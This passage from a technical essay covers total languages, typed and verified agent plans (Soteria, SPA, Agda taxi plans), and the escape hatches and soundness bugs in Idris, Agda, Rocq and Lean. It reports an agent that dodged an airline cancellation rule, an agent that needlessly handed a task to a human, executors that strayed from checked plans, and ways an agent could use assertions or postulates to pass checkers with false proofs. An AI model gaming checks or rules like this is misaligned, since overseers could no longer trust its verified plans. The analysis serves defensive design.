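McBride uses this to answer the objection that total languages give up Turing completeness, the ability to express every possible computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves from one state to the next and stops if it reaches a halting state. McBride's two-line description of an arbitrary machine returns the machine's state if it has stopped, and otherwise requests the result for the next state. A total language accepts this description for every Turing machine, including those that never stop.

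If the description is to run without a limit, the system around the language still has to run it. McBride grants that a pedant could therefore call the language incomplete, but he thinks the objection mainly shows that people should say which way of running programs they mean. In his view, a total language can do everything a partial one can, so he denies that totality is a sacrifice.

Agent plans already have an executor outside the language, so his argument applies to them directly. The firm could let its executor answer recursive requests without limit, and agents could then submit any program, but the reviewer would know only that each step of such a program ends. It seems better to accept such programs only with a fuel limit or a proof that they terminate.

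### Why a total language can't contain its own evaluator

McBride's method doesn't remove every limit. The diagonal argument that ruled out a perfect checker also rules out an evaluator for a total language written in that same language. Give every program from numbers to numbers a code number, for instance by reading its text as one long number, and suppose that someone has written the evaluator:

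`eval : Nat -> Nat -> Nat`

If `c` is the code of a program `f`, then `eval c n` equals `f n`. Now define

`d n = eval n n + 1`

This is also a program in the language, so it has a code, `k`. Since `eval k k` is then `d k`, the definition gives

`d k = d k + 1`

which is impossible, so the language can't contain `eval`.

In an ordinary language the same definitions are harmless. To compute `d k`, the evaluator has to run `d` on `k`, which starts the evaluator on `d` and `k` again, so the program never finishes, just like Turner's `loop`.

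Strictly speaking, no total language can express every terminating program. A total language cannot express its own evaluator, which always terminates because every program it runs does. Turner points out that a stronger total language can contain the evaluator of a weaker one, which gives a hierarchy of languages with no top.

### The self-interpreter of 2016

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Brown and Palsberg nevertheless present a self-interpreter for System Fω, the total language on which Dhall is based. They explain that the type checker rules out the construction that leads to the contradiction.

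Their interpreter takes typed representations instead of code numbers. A program of type `A` has a representation of type `Exp A`, which the interpreter turns back into a value of type `A`. In `eval n n`, `n` is both the code of a function and that function's input. With typed representations, `n` would need type `Exp (A -> B)` as the code and type `A` as the input. For ordinary functions, `A` would then have to be the same type as `Exp (A -> B)` and so contain itself, which Fω doesn't allow. Generic functions complicate this, but applying `d` to its own representation still needn't be well-typed, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply.

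Érdi (2015), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a talk about the paper, explains the simplest version of the interpreter. A representation has to be data, so nothing in it may be left to compute. The expression `overdue invs` doesn't qualify, because the compiler can evaluate it. Brown and Palsberg put a marker in front of each function that the program applies, and make the marker a parameter:

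`\mark => mark overdue invs`

Nothing here can run until `mark` is supplied. The interpreter supplies the identity function, which returns `overdue` unchanged and so recovers the original expression. A more elaborate representation in the same paper also lets programs measure an expression's size or test whether it is in normal form.

Brown and Palsberg's kind of interpreter recovers a program rather than evaluating its text. In Érdi's example, it would turn the text "3 + 5" into the expression 3 + 5, while an evaluator in the stricter sense would turn the same text into the text "8". Mathematics and Computation's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) builds an interpreter for System T that meets the same definition, but says that the construction abuses the definition and asks readers for a better one.

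The limits of typed representations seem less settled. Verkleij's thesis *A study in meta* finds that a self-evaluator for a total language of this kind is possible. Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* states that no program of the stricter kind exists yet for any such language. The two may simply define evaluation differently.

The impossibility result applies again when programs are represented as text. In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) consider an interpreter that receives any program as a number, checks its types itself, and returns a special value if the check fails. All programs now have representations of the same type, so the type checker no longer prevents `d` from being applied to its own code. Given a helper that combines the code of a function with the code of its argument, they derive the same contradiction as before, even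 for Fω. This version of the result is the relevant one for agents because their plans normally arrive as text.

### What the limit excludes in practice

A total plan can't take the text of an arbitrary plan in its own language and run it to the end. Suppose the firm wants a total Idris program that reads any total Idris plan and counts the emails it would send if every tool gave a fixed answer. A plan can compute a number with any function that total Idris can express, then send that many emails. The counting program would therefore amount to an evaluator for total Idris, which can't itself be total, by the diagonal argument.

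The firm can work around this in three ways. The program can stop after a fixed number of steps and report that it found no answer. Brown's evaluator for System T, written in System T, works with such a limit. The program can also restrict itself to a much weaker language, such as the lists of steps that the Dhall plan produces. Or it can pass the text to the executor in a tool call, but then the firm has to assume that the call returns.

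The limit doesn't affect `calls`, which can rehearse every possible value of type `Plan`, because these values aren't text. The compiler has already checked their types, and the language evaluates the functions inside them in the usual way. A total program can also read a plan's text without running it. Turner notes that programmers can write a compiler for a total language in that language, and he considers this far more important in practice than writing an interpreter. By the same reasoning, an agent could write a total program that scans other agents' plans for forbidden imports.

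The limit does apply to some proofs. McBride notes that every total language has termination claims that one can state in it but not prove, including the claim that its own evaluator always finishes. A reviewer who wants a proof that every total Idris program terminates would need a stronger system.

Sending reminders, following cursors up to a limit and searching for a faulty invoice are far from this boundary, since each can be proved to end with a short argument about a number that decreases at each step. An agent is more likely to fail because it can't find the proof than because none exists, and it can then use a countdown instead.

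## What happened when plans were checked by types or proofs before running?

If a plan is just a list of actions, a computer can often prove it correct on its own. A group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh demonstrated this in 2020 and 2021 with plans it checked in Agda. The plans came from classical planners, not language models. A classical planner is a search program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

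Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) argued in *Proof-Carrying Plans* for checking plans because even well-understood planning algorithms can return incorrect ones, and nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner. Checking one finished plan is much easier than verifying the program that found it.

### A taxi plan in Agda

In 2021, Hill and colleagues illustrated the method with three taxis, three people and three locations. Taxi 1 and person 1 start at location 1, taxi 2 and person 2 at location 2, and taxi 3 and person 3 at location 3. The goal is to have taxi 1 at location 2, person 1 at location 3 and person 3 at location 1. A planner might return these three actions:

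| Action | What must be true before it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 3 drives person 3 from location 3 to 1 | both are at location 3 | both are at location 1 |
| Taxi 1 drives empty from location 1 to 2 | taxi 1 is at location 1 | taxi 1 is at location 2 |
| Taxi 3 drives person 1 from location 1 to 3 | both are at location 1 | both are at location 3 |

In Agda, a world is a list of true facts, such as "taxi 1 is at location 1", and any fact not on the list counts as false. A plan is a list of actions that ends with `halt`. The central type, written

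`Γ ⊢ plan : world ⇝ goal`

means "this plan leads from this world to this goal", where `Γ` records what each action requires and changes. A value of this type is a proof, and there are only two rules for building one. In simplified form:

```
halt : world satisfies goal
     → Γ ⊢ halt : world ⇝ goal

seq  : world satisfies the preconditions of a
     → Γ ⊢ rest : (world after a) ⇝ goal
     → Γ ⊢ (a ∷ rest) : world ⇝ goal
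```

A plan may stop if the goal already holds. It may start with the action `a` if the preconditions of `a` hold now and the rest of the plan leads from the resulting state to the goal. The proof for the taxi plan uses `seq` three times and `halt` once.

If we swap the first and last actions, taxi 3 has to pick up person 1 at location 1 while it is still at location 3. The `seq` rule then requires a proof that taxi 3 is at location 1. No such proof exists, so Agda rejects the plan.

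The group had already proved in 2019 that the rules are sound. If a proof of `Γ ⊢ plan : world ⇝ goal` exists, then carrying out the plan in that world produces a world that satisfies the goal. The argument takes the two rules in turn. `halt` changes nothing, and its premise is that the goal holds. For `seq`, carrying out `a` produces exactly the world from which the rest of the plan leads to the goal. The theorem covers only the model, so it doesn't rule out failures the model leaves out, such as a flat tyre.

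These plans are finite lists of steps with no branches or loops, so totality isn't needed to make them end and matters here only for the proofs.

### Adding fuel and fairness

A planner can't take everything into account. It doesn't know how much fuel a taxi will use in tomorrow's traffic, and the basic planning language has no functions with which to define fairness. Hill and colleagues add such conditions to the handler, the function that carries out a single action. An ordinary handler takes an action and a world and returns a new world. The version with fuel has the type

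`Action → World × Fuel (suc n) → World × Fuel n`

so it needs at least one unit of fuel and returns one unit less. The function that runs the plan can't call this handler with an empty tank, so it must have a separate case for running out. In that case it returns an error with the failed action and the current world. In the example, all taxis share one tank and each action uses one unit. Three units are enough for the whole plan. With two, the plan stops before the last action and person 1 is still waiting at location 1.

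Agda therefore proves that no taxi sets off without fuel, but not that the plan will reach its goal. To check whether it will, the user can first run the plan in a simulation. If the simulation reaches the goal, the real run will too, as long as it doesn't deviate from the simulation.

The fairness condition limits how far each gender's share of paying trips may fall below its share of the drivers, by a margin the user sets. Suppose one of the three drivers is a woman and the margin is 10, which allows a shortfall of about a tenth. She makes up 33 percent of the drivers, rounded down, so she must get at least 30 percent of the trips. The two men together must get at least 60 percent. After 30 trips, she must have driven between 9 and 12.

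The condition doesn't apply until there have been ten trips per driver, because the first few trips can't be expected to balance. The taxi plan has only two paying trips, so it would pass no matter who drove. If a longer plan fails, the error contains a proof that the next trip would be unfair. The group hoped to use these errors to repair plans, but in 2021 a failed plan simply stopped.

The 2020 paper's software translated the planner's files into Agda and generated the proofs. By 2021 the group had changed its Agda definitions, so it entered the taxi problem and its plan by hand, although a general solver still found the proof. In both versions, somebody has to write the fuel or fairness condition, the matching handler and the function that runs the plan. That work might be worthwhile for a firm that runs thousands of similar plans, but probably not for a single plan.

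### Soteria's plans with branches

An agent that deals with customers can't commit to a fixed list of actions, because what it should do next depends on what the tools return. *Soteria*, from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, has a language model write plans with branches and checks them before the agent makes any tool call. Each plan consists of named states. A state makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state, possibly depending on a condition. In a simplified version of its notation, a plan for a single invoice could look like this:

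```
def look_up():
    inv = call(GetInvoice, id)
    goto(decide)

def decide():
    if inv.daysLate > 30:
        goto(send)
    else:
        goto(leave_alone)

def send():
    ok = call(Remind, inv)
    goto(done)

accepting(done)
halting(leave_alone)
```

The last two lines name the states in which the plan may end. `done` means the plan has completed its task, and `leave_alone` means the rules don't allow it to continue.

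Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that finds many proofs automatically. Dafny infers what must be true in each state, such as that the invoice is more than 30 days late in `send`. It then checks three properties.

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's stated requirements, such as a positive payment amount.
- The plan can't get stuck. This resembles a coverage check, but Dafny can also reason about numbers. If the agent had written one branch for more than 30 days and one for fewer than 30, the check would fail because an invoice exactly 30 days late has no branch.
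- Every possible run obeys the firm's rules about which calls must come before or after others.

Suppose the firm requires a call to `CheckUnpaid` before each reminder. Soteria adds a log to the plan that records all calls and exists only for the proof. At each end state, Dafny must prove that every `Remind` in the log follows a `CheckUnpaid` call that returned `True` for the same invoice. On the path through `send`, the log contains a `Remind` but no `CheckUnpaid`, so the proof fails. The model receives a message identifying the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times.

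A totality checker would accept this plan, because only the firm's own rule makes it wrong. Soteria's users therefore have to write such rules precisely, which took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in its evaluation. A language model drafted formulas from the written policies, and people checked and completed them. The final sets contained 98 formulas.

People are still needed to check language models' translations into formal languages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Human checks also miss errors. *Soteria* reports that a later audit of its results found wrong and missing formulas despite such checks.

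### Results on 207 tasks

*Soteria* tested its system on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks with files and documents. It compared the system with an agent that had no safeguards and with three existing safeguards, which check each tool call while the agent runs. With Soteria, none of the four language models broke a rule in any task. Without it, no model avoided violations in more than 93 percent of tasks on any benchmark.

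The perfect score is less surprising than it looks. Soteria also has a runtime monitor, which blocks any call that would break a rule, and the evaluation counted violations of the same rules. The more interesting result is that agents also completed more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first with the best alternative and then with Soteria:

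| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Part of the improvement came from agents that no longer gave up. In one retail task, Opus without a plan found the customer, the order and the right product in eleven tool calls, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. Without a plan, Opus made the change in only 57 percent of the retail tasks that required one. A plan that names the exchange as the next step makes the agent less likely to give up at that point.

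Other agents found ways around the rules. GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel a booking that the airline's rules didn't allow it to cancel, so it upgraded the booking to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave it full credit because the booking was gone at the end.

The gains in the table are less certain than they look, because each figure comes from one attempt per task. The team repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit of three retries. Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the best alternative 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, versus 32 to 34 cents for the alternatives.

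### Why checked plans still broke the rules

*Soteria* also reports what happened on the airline tasks when the team added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Parts in use | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without a check | 13 | 27 |
| Plan checked with Dafny | 10 | 24 |
| Checked plan with reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| All of these and the runtime monitor | 0 | 0 |

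Checking the plans removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. This may be because Soteria goes ahead with the best plan it has when the model runs out of retries, even if Dafny couldn't verify every rule. It may also be because the executor is itself a language model, which receives the plan as a flowchart but can call any tool.

The second reason probably matters more. With reusable parts, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, yet without the monitor it broke the rules 12 times. A proof about a plan guarantees little if the agent doesn't follow the plan. An executor for plan trees can't deviate this way, because it is an ordinary program that makes only the calls in the tree.

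Soteria has a similar strict mode that accepts only fully verified plans, but the evaluation used the more permissive mode. The strict mode can be inconvenient. For example, if a customer asks the agent to cancel one booking and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, the strict mode blocks the harmless lookup.

The experiment didn't test the monitor without plan checks, so it can't show whether the checks are still useful once the monitor is running. There is some reason to think they are. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. When Soteria's monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in its plan for a permitted way to continue. Checking the whole plan can also establish that it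 includes a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor can't force the agent to take.

### Reusable parts

Each reusable sub-plan covers one standard procedure, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Soteria verifies a sub-plan once and then treats it like a tool, with a contract that states what the sub-plan requires and guarantees. A larger plan can call the sub-plan without repeating its steps.

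*Soteria* verified plans in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also raised the share of plans that passed at the first attempt from a quarter to about half, and reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8.

Sub-plans also changed the kind of failures that remained. Without them, the model often had to redesign a plan that broke a rule, and repeated attempts didn't help much. With them, most failures were syntax errors, which the model could fix after reading the error message. A firm that wanted agents to write Idris plans could similarly give them a library of prewritten total functions, such as `fetchUpTo` and `retry`, so they would rarely have to write their own recursion.

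### Does Soteria allow loops?

The appendix to *Soteria* states that the system rejects any plan where a chain of `goto`s leads back to an earlier state. Dafny has to go through the states in order, which a loop would make impossible. A plan with eight states therefore passes through at most eight states before it ends, so it needs no termination check.

The ban excludes `nag`, which keeps sending reminders, but it also excludes the harmless `retry`. To allow three attempts, the agent has to write three states. The grammar still includes a `for_each` action, which applies an operation to each item in a collection. If the collection is finite, as a list must be, this doesn't prevent termination either.

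Sub-plans need the same restriction. When Soteria checks a plan, it assumes that each sub-plan will meet its contract. If two sub-plans could call each other, each might pass by relying on the other's contract, which is circular reasoning, and when run they would call each other forever. A firm that copies the design should make sure that its sub-plans can't call each other in a circle.

### SPA: loops only over collections

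*SPA* protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The language model writes the whole plan before any tool runs and never sees what the tools return, so hidden instructions can't change the plan.

A plan can contain only six kinds of steps. It can call a tool, retrieve a stored result, show something to the user, choose between two branches, go through a collection, or ask a separate language model without access to tools to extract information from text. In a shorthand for SPA's JSON, the invoice plan could look like this:

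```
tool ListOpen -> invoices
loop inv over invoices:
  if inv.daysLate gt 30:
    tool Remind { invoice: inv }
tool Store { text: "Reminders finished" }
```

Every such plan ends as long as every tool and model call returns, because a loop runs once per item, like a fold in Dhall. A reader can see this from the list of allowed steps.

The tradeoff is that SPA can express much less than Dhall. It has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, and a value created inside a loop isn't available after the loop ends. The plan above can't count the reminders, so its summary doesn't include a count.

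SPA also lacks a full coverage check. Its validator checks that every variable exists before a step uses it, but not that every invoice has a `daysLate` field. If the tool's declared format allows the field to be missing and the twelfth invoice lacks it, the executor stops at that invoice, with some reminders already sent. A plan can test for the field first, but SPA doesn't require it to.

SPA mainly checks where information comes from. Each value has one label for how secret it is and another for how trustworthy it is. A value computed from several others is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Before the plan runs, the checker follows these labels through every step and rejects the plan if, for example, an account number from an unknown sender's email could reach a payment tool.

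The labels also track which data affects the plan's decisions. Every step inside a loop depends on the collection being looped over, because the collection's length determines how often the step runs. If the firm labels the billing system's answers as untrusted and requires trusted input for `Remind`, the checker rejects the invoice plan, even if the reminder's text is fixed.

Agents completed 53 percent of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark without the strict label check and 29 percent with it. The check rejected about half of the plans. It also reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attempts to none. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted text had probably already stopped most of the other attacks.

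When a plan is rejected, *Soteria* sends the model an error message and prompts it for a better plan, while *SPA* abandons the request so that nobody can use the checker's responses to adjust an unsafe plan until it passes. *SPA*'s executor follows an accepted plan exactly, so it doesn't need a monitor to catch deviations.

### Typed plans that may never end

Several other systems check an agent's program with types but don't guarantee that it terminates. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), agents write Haskell programs, which must pass the type checker before they run. A program's type can limit what it may do, for instance to a fixed set of operations on a bibliography. A program can start another agent by calling the function `agent`. The type of the surrounding program also restricts the new agent, so an agent can't escape its limits by delegating.

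If a language enforces a property for every well-typed program, and agents can run only well-typed programs, then the whole system has that property. Haskell doesn't enforce termination, so one agent could ask another to handle the remaining invoices, the second could pass the same request to a third, and so on forever.

Switching to a total language would require changing the function `agent` as well as the compiler. The function runs program text written in its own language, and no total language can contain an evaluator for itself. So `agent` would have to become a tool call that the executor handles, preferably with a limit on how many agents can start one another.

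*ETAS* (2026) describes a new language in which the type of every tool, agent and workflow lists the outside operations it may request. This lets the compiler separate local computation from requests to the outside world, much as the plan tree does. A reviewer could tell from the type that a workflow never sends email, but not whether the workflow ends.

Pact, a typed language for agent workflows from June 2026, checks some parts of a plan even later. A language model can generate new types, rules and pieces of workflow while the plan is running, and Pact checks each piece when it arrives and tries to repair any that don't fit. Pact cut the model's output to nearly a third and halved the running time compared with programs that rely on ordinary runtime assertions.

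Like Idris, Pact can reject a badly typed step before it does any harm. But a reviewer can't approve the whole plan in advance, because some of its steps don't exist yet. Checking each step also doesn't prove that the plan will eventually stop producing new ones.

### Does AILANG guarantee termination?

The design notes for AILANG, the language for AI authors that has no loops, make the much stronger claim that it enforces structural recursion and guarantees termination. The rest of its documentation gives little support for this.

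- AILANG's implementation status page covers releases up to December 2025. It lists recursion and a check for missing cases among the working features, but lists no termination checker, either as finished or as planned.
- The vision page of AILANG explains "total functions" as functions that don't crash and that handle every pattern. That describes coverage, not termination.
- A table of example programs in AILANG's documentation from October 2025 includes a quicksort that runs successfully. A compiler that enforced structural recursion would reject quicksort in its usual form, as Idris does.
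- AILANG's list of known limitations explains that the compiler rejects the Y combinator. It recommends ordinary named functions instead and mentions no restriction on how they call themselves.

Most likely, these releases checked for missing cases but not for termination, and the design notes described a goal. Version 0.4.0 did not yet meet the promise of no crashes either. According to the same list of limitations, adding 3.14 and 2.71 with an anonymous function crashed it because the compiler had assumed whole numbers.

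Version 0.14.3 of AILANG (2026) came out in May, so a newer release may have added the termination check. Compiling a function that calls itself on `n + 1` would test this, since the design notes say the compiler rejects that example. Until someone runs that test, a reviewer should assume that an AILANG plan may pass the type checker and still run forever.

AILANG's limits on outside operations may be more useful for agent plans. Edmondson's *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* describes function types that specify which outside operations a program may use and how often. The type `string -> string ! {IO @limit=3, FS}` allows at most three uses of the console, permits file access, and rules out the network by omitting it. If email had the same limit, `nag` could email customers at most three times, whereas a termination proof wouldn't set a maximum.

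### Do agents use total languages for their plans?

None of these systems for language-model agents uses Agda, Idris, Dhall or Lean as its plan format. *Soteria* translates its own notation into Dafny, SPA uses JSON, *Language-Based Agent Control* uses Haskell, and the others define new languages. The plans the Heriot-Watt group checked in Agda came from classical planners. In 2021, Hill and colleagues knew of nobody else who had applied dependent types to AI plans. They thought Idris or Lean would have worked as well as Agda.

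The results therefore don't measure how an agent would perform if it had to write its plans in one of these languages, but they suggest why designers have managed without such languages. *Soteria* forbids cycles and SPA allows loops only over collections, so their plans end without a termination checker. Many researchers don't consider plans that could run forever. Dantas and colleagues, for example, define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions.

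SPA's designers also wanted a language that models could write reliably, so they chose a few uniform kinds of steps over a general-purpose language. This seems the better choice for a plan that goes through a list of invoices and sends reminders, because the format guarantees that the plan terminates and the reviewer has much less to learn than with Idris.

A total language becomes more attractive when the plan needs a loop that doesn't run over an existing collection. To follow up to 20 "next page" cursors in *Soteria* or SPA, an agent has to write the same step 20 times or leave the loop to a tool. In Idris, `fetchUpTo` does it in a few lines, and raising the limit to 50 means editing one number. The search for a faulty invoice is even harder in SPA, which has no operation for splitting a list in half.

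## How far can the checker itself be trusted?

An agent that submits `nag`, the plan that sends reminders until no invoice is overdue, gets an error because the plan may never end. It can limit the number of rounds, or it can add one word:

```
nag : Plan ()
nag = Call ListOpen (\invs => case overdue invs of
        []         => Done ()
        (inv :: _) =>
          Call (Remind inv) (\_ => assert_total nag))
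```

`assert_total` makes Idris skip the termination check for the expression that follows. Idris then accepts `nag` as a total function even though it can still email customers forever.

A programmer who writes `assert_total` has usually thought about why the function ends, but an agent may add it only because doing so removed the same error message in other people's code. The risk grows if a system keeps sending rejected plans back to the model until one passes, or if a developer trains the model to get plans accepted. Both reward plans that pass the checker, whether or not they end. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the checker and the options it ran with.

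### Kinds of escape hatches

Idris 2 and Agda have similar escape hatches under different names:

| What the programmer does | Idris 2 | Agda |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts that a definition is total | `assert_total`, `assert_smaller` | `TERMINATING` |
| Uses a value without constructing it | `believe_me` | `postulate` |
| Turns off a check | `partial`, `covering` | `NON_TERMINATING`, `NON_COVERING`, `NO_POSITIVITY_CHECK` |
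| Brings in code from another language | `%foreign` | `COMPILE` |

The Agda names in capitals are pragmas, which are instructions to the compiler inside special comments.

Idris's totality checker accepts an `assert_smaller` assertion whether or not it is true. `sendUpTo`, which counts down a machine integer, passes if the agent writes `assert_smaller n (n - 1)` in the recursive call. This tells Idris that n − 1 is smaller than n, which is true because an earlier equation handles zero. But `assert_smaller n (n - 2)` also passes, and if that version starts at an odd number, it skips zero and can run forever. *Notes on Totality Checking* warns that whoever uses `assert_smaller` becomes responsible for proving totality.

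The assertions are more dangerous than `partial`, because a plan marked `total` can't call partial functions but can call a function that passed the checker only because of an assertion.

Foreign functions are probably the most dangerous of all. The checker can't inspect a function written in C, so it relies on the function's declared type, which may be wrong. An agent could declare a C function as an ordinary function from invoices to truth values, even though it deletes a file whenever it runs. The file would then be deleted while the executor was still working out the next tool call, even though the type `Tool` has no constructor for deleting files.

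### From one false assertion to a crash

A single false assertion can also make the types in the rest of the program meaningless. *Notes on Totality Checking* demonstrates this with `Void`, the type that has no values. With different names, its example looks like this:

```
absurdity : Bits8 -> Void
absurdity n = absurdity (assert_smaller n n)

fromVoid : Void -> a
fromVoid _ impossible

convert : a -> b
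convert _ = fromVoid (absurdity 0)

main : IO ()
main = putStrLn (convert 0)
```

1. `absurdity` calls itself on the same number forever. The assertion claims that `n` is smaller than `n`, and the checker believes it. Idris now has a supposedly total function that returns a value of `Void`.
2. `fromVoid` turns a value of `Void` into a value of any type. This is a legitimate total function. It needs no cases because no value of `Void` exists.
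3. `convert` combines the two and turns a value of any type into a value of any other type. Idris accepts it as total because it calls only functions that Idris considers total.
4. `main` converts the number 0 into text and prints it. There is no such text, so the tutorial's program crashes with the message "No clauses".

The crash happens in a line that contains no assertion, which makes the cause hard to find in a larger program.

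A flaw in the checker is a bigger problem for proofs than for programs, because nobody needs to run a proof, so no crash will expose a bad one. If the firm asks for a proof that no customer receives two reminders, the agent can submit `convert 0`, which has the right type whatever the plan does.

In Agda a pragma is enough. With one extra line, Agda accepts an example from Jacques, a "proof" that refers only to itself:

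```
{-# TERMINATING #-}
wrong : 0 ≡ 1
wrong = wrong
```

### Agda's safe mode

Agda has a compiler option, `--safe`, that turns off the features known to make false proofs possible. The manual of Agda lists about two dozen restrictions. The ones that matter most for plans are these:

- Postulates and unfinished proofs are errors.
- No pragma or option may switch off the checks for termination, coverage, strict positivity or universe levels (the rule that keeps the type of all types from containing itself).
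- `COMPILE` pragmas are errors, because they can change what a definition means when the program runs. An agent could otherwise prove something about the Agda version of `overdue` and run a Haskell version that returns every invoice.
- Programs can't make system calls during type checking, so a plan can't run commands on the reviewer's computer while Agda checks it.

If safe mode looked only at the plan's own file, an agent could get around it with a second file:

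```
module Helpers where

postulate anything : (A : Set) → A
```

The plan could then import `Helpers` and use `anything` to prove whatever the firm had asked for, without containing any forbidden words itself. Agda prevents this by requiring every module that a safe module imports, directly or indirectly, to be safe too.

An unsafe module may import a safe one, though not the reverse, which suits the division between plan and executor. Abel and colleagues had to label their executor `NON_TERMINATING`, and any executor that sends real emails needs foreign code. The firm can write such an executor in an unsafe module that imports the agent's safe plan.

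### Sized types and guardedness

A plan meant to run forever needs either Agda's guardedness check or its sized types, and Agda's safe mode restricts which of them it can use. An older version of the Agda manual explains why using both is unsound. With both switched on, a programmer can define a type that is inductive and coinductive at once. A program can then "prove" anything by building an infinite value of this type and recursing through it as though it were finite.

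Safe mode originally banned only the combination. According to the Agda 2.6.2 release notes, the developers later banned sized types from safe mode altogether because of several known soundness problems with sized types themselves. The `--safe` entry in Agda's *Command-line options* still mentions only the combination, but the current page on safe mode lists sized types as incompatible even when used alone.

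For the daily invoice service, this rules out the version of `andThen` that uses sized types. `repeat invoicePlan` still works, but it needs the `--guardedness` option, which is allowed in safe mode but off by default.

### The same discipline in Idris 2

Idris 2 has no single option that does what `--safe` does. The compiler flag `--total` makes totality the default, but as `convert` shows, Idris counts a function as total even if it depends on a false assertion. The firm itself would have to search every plan and every imported module for the escape hatches.

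A complete ban on assertions is awkward because some are harmless, such as the one in the tutorial's code for printing a tree. The Idris 2 standard library also contains assertions. The firm could accept those in a fixed version of the library, which many people have read, and ban them in any code an agent writes.

Even this wouldn't make Idris 2 safe for proofs. The type of `Type` is `Type` itself, which the Idris 2 FAQ has long listed as something that will change. Girard showed that this rule allows programs that never end, and it also allows proofs of false statements. Agda permits it only with an option that safe mode forbids. Unless a recent release has fixed this, a proof in Idris 2 is weak evidence if its author may want to cheat. It is still good evidence against honest mistakes, because an agent planning reminders is very unlikely to write Girard's paradox by accident.

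### Bugs in Agda

Safe mode can fail too. The release notes on Stackage's *Agda* page for version 2.9.0, the newest in November 2026, list 21 closed "consistency issues", which are bugs that could undermine Agda's proofs.

Agda 2.8.0 introduced a bug that allowed postulates, which are statements assumed without proof, in safe mode. One of the fixes in 2.9.0 bans postulates inside `let` expressions, which define local names. A firm that relied on `--safe` alone could have accepted a proof that assumed its own conclusion.

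Another bug had existed since version 2.5.2, released in 2016. Agda lets a programmer name the group of local definitions attached to an equation so that other code can use them. If the equation also used the `with` construct, other code could pass these definitions arguments of the wrong type, which allowed a proof of the empty type. Agda 2.9.0 forbids the combination.

A third bug was in the termination checker itself. Agda allows constructors with irrelevant arguments, which it ignores when it compares two values. If `c` is such a constructor, then `c x` and `c (c x)` count as equal. In some patterns, the checker still treated an irrelevant argument as smaller than the value containing it. A function could then keep calling itself on arguments that the checker counted as smaller but Agda treated as equal.

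Agda's built-in function `primFloatDecode`, which splits a decimal number into its parts, never finished when its input was 0.0, both in compiled programs and in the type checker. Agda doesn't check the code of its built-in functions for termination, so a plan that called this one could have passed every check and then frozen on an invoice for zero euros.

Most of these bugs involve features that an invoice plan has no reason to use. Someone who wants a false proof can search for such bugs, but a plan written in good faith with lists, numbers and tool calls would rarely trigger one. Decimal numbers are an exception, because they are common in billing.

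### Bugs in Rocq and Lean

Rocq is older than Agda and has far more users, but its termination checker, called the guard checker, has had similar problems. Version 9.1, released on 15 September 2025, fixed incorrect guard checking that had made inconsistencies possible. Rocq Prover (2025) lists this fix as the release's first highlight.

More reports followed on 24 August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in all versions of Rocq up to 9.2.0. The guard checker keeps a description of which parts of a value count as smaller. A program could use an equation between two types to change the type of its recursive argument, and the checker kept using the old description. Red Hat's *Bug 2523146* (2026) tracks a related flaw in functions that take other functions as arguments. Fedora, a Linux distribution, shipped the fix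 with Rocq 9.3.0, and Red Hat closed the report on 6 October.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a flaw in how Rocq restores universe checking. A programmer can switch the check off inside one module, and Rocq should switch it back on at the end. Up to version 9.2.0, the kernel, the core program that decides whether to accept a proof, kept its own copy of the setting and left the check off. Rocq would still have reported the check as on to a reviewer who queried it. Rejecting any plan that touches such settings is therefore safer than querying them afterwards. Fedora fixed this flaw with Rocq 9.3.0 too, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026).

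As Jacques explains, Lean translates recursive functions into a fixed recursion operation for each data type before passing them to its kernel, so the kernel needs no termination checker. This removes one possible source of errors, but the kernel can still have other bugs.

In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that an AI could exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, though this had been rare so far. Over the following nine months, people working with AI systems found at least three flaws that such a proof could use:

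- On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a program had to run inside the same process as the kernel during checking.
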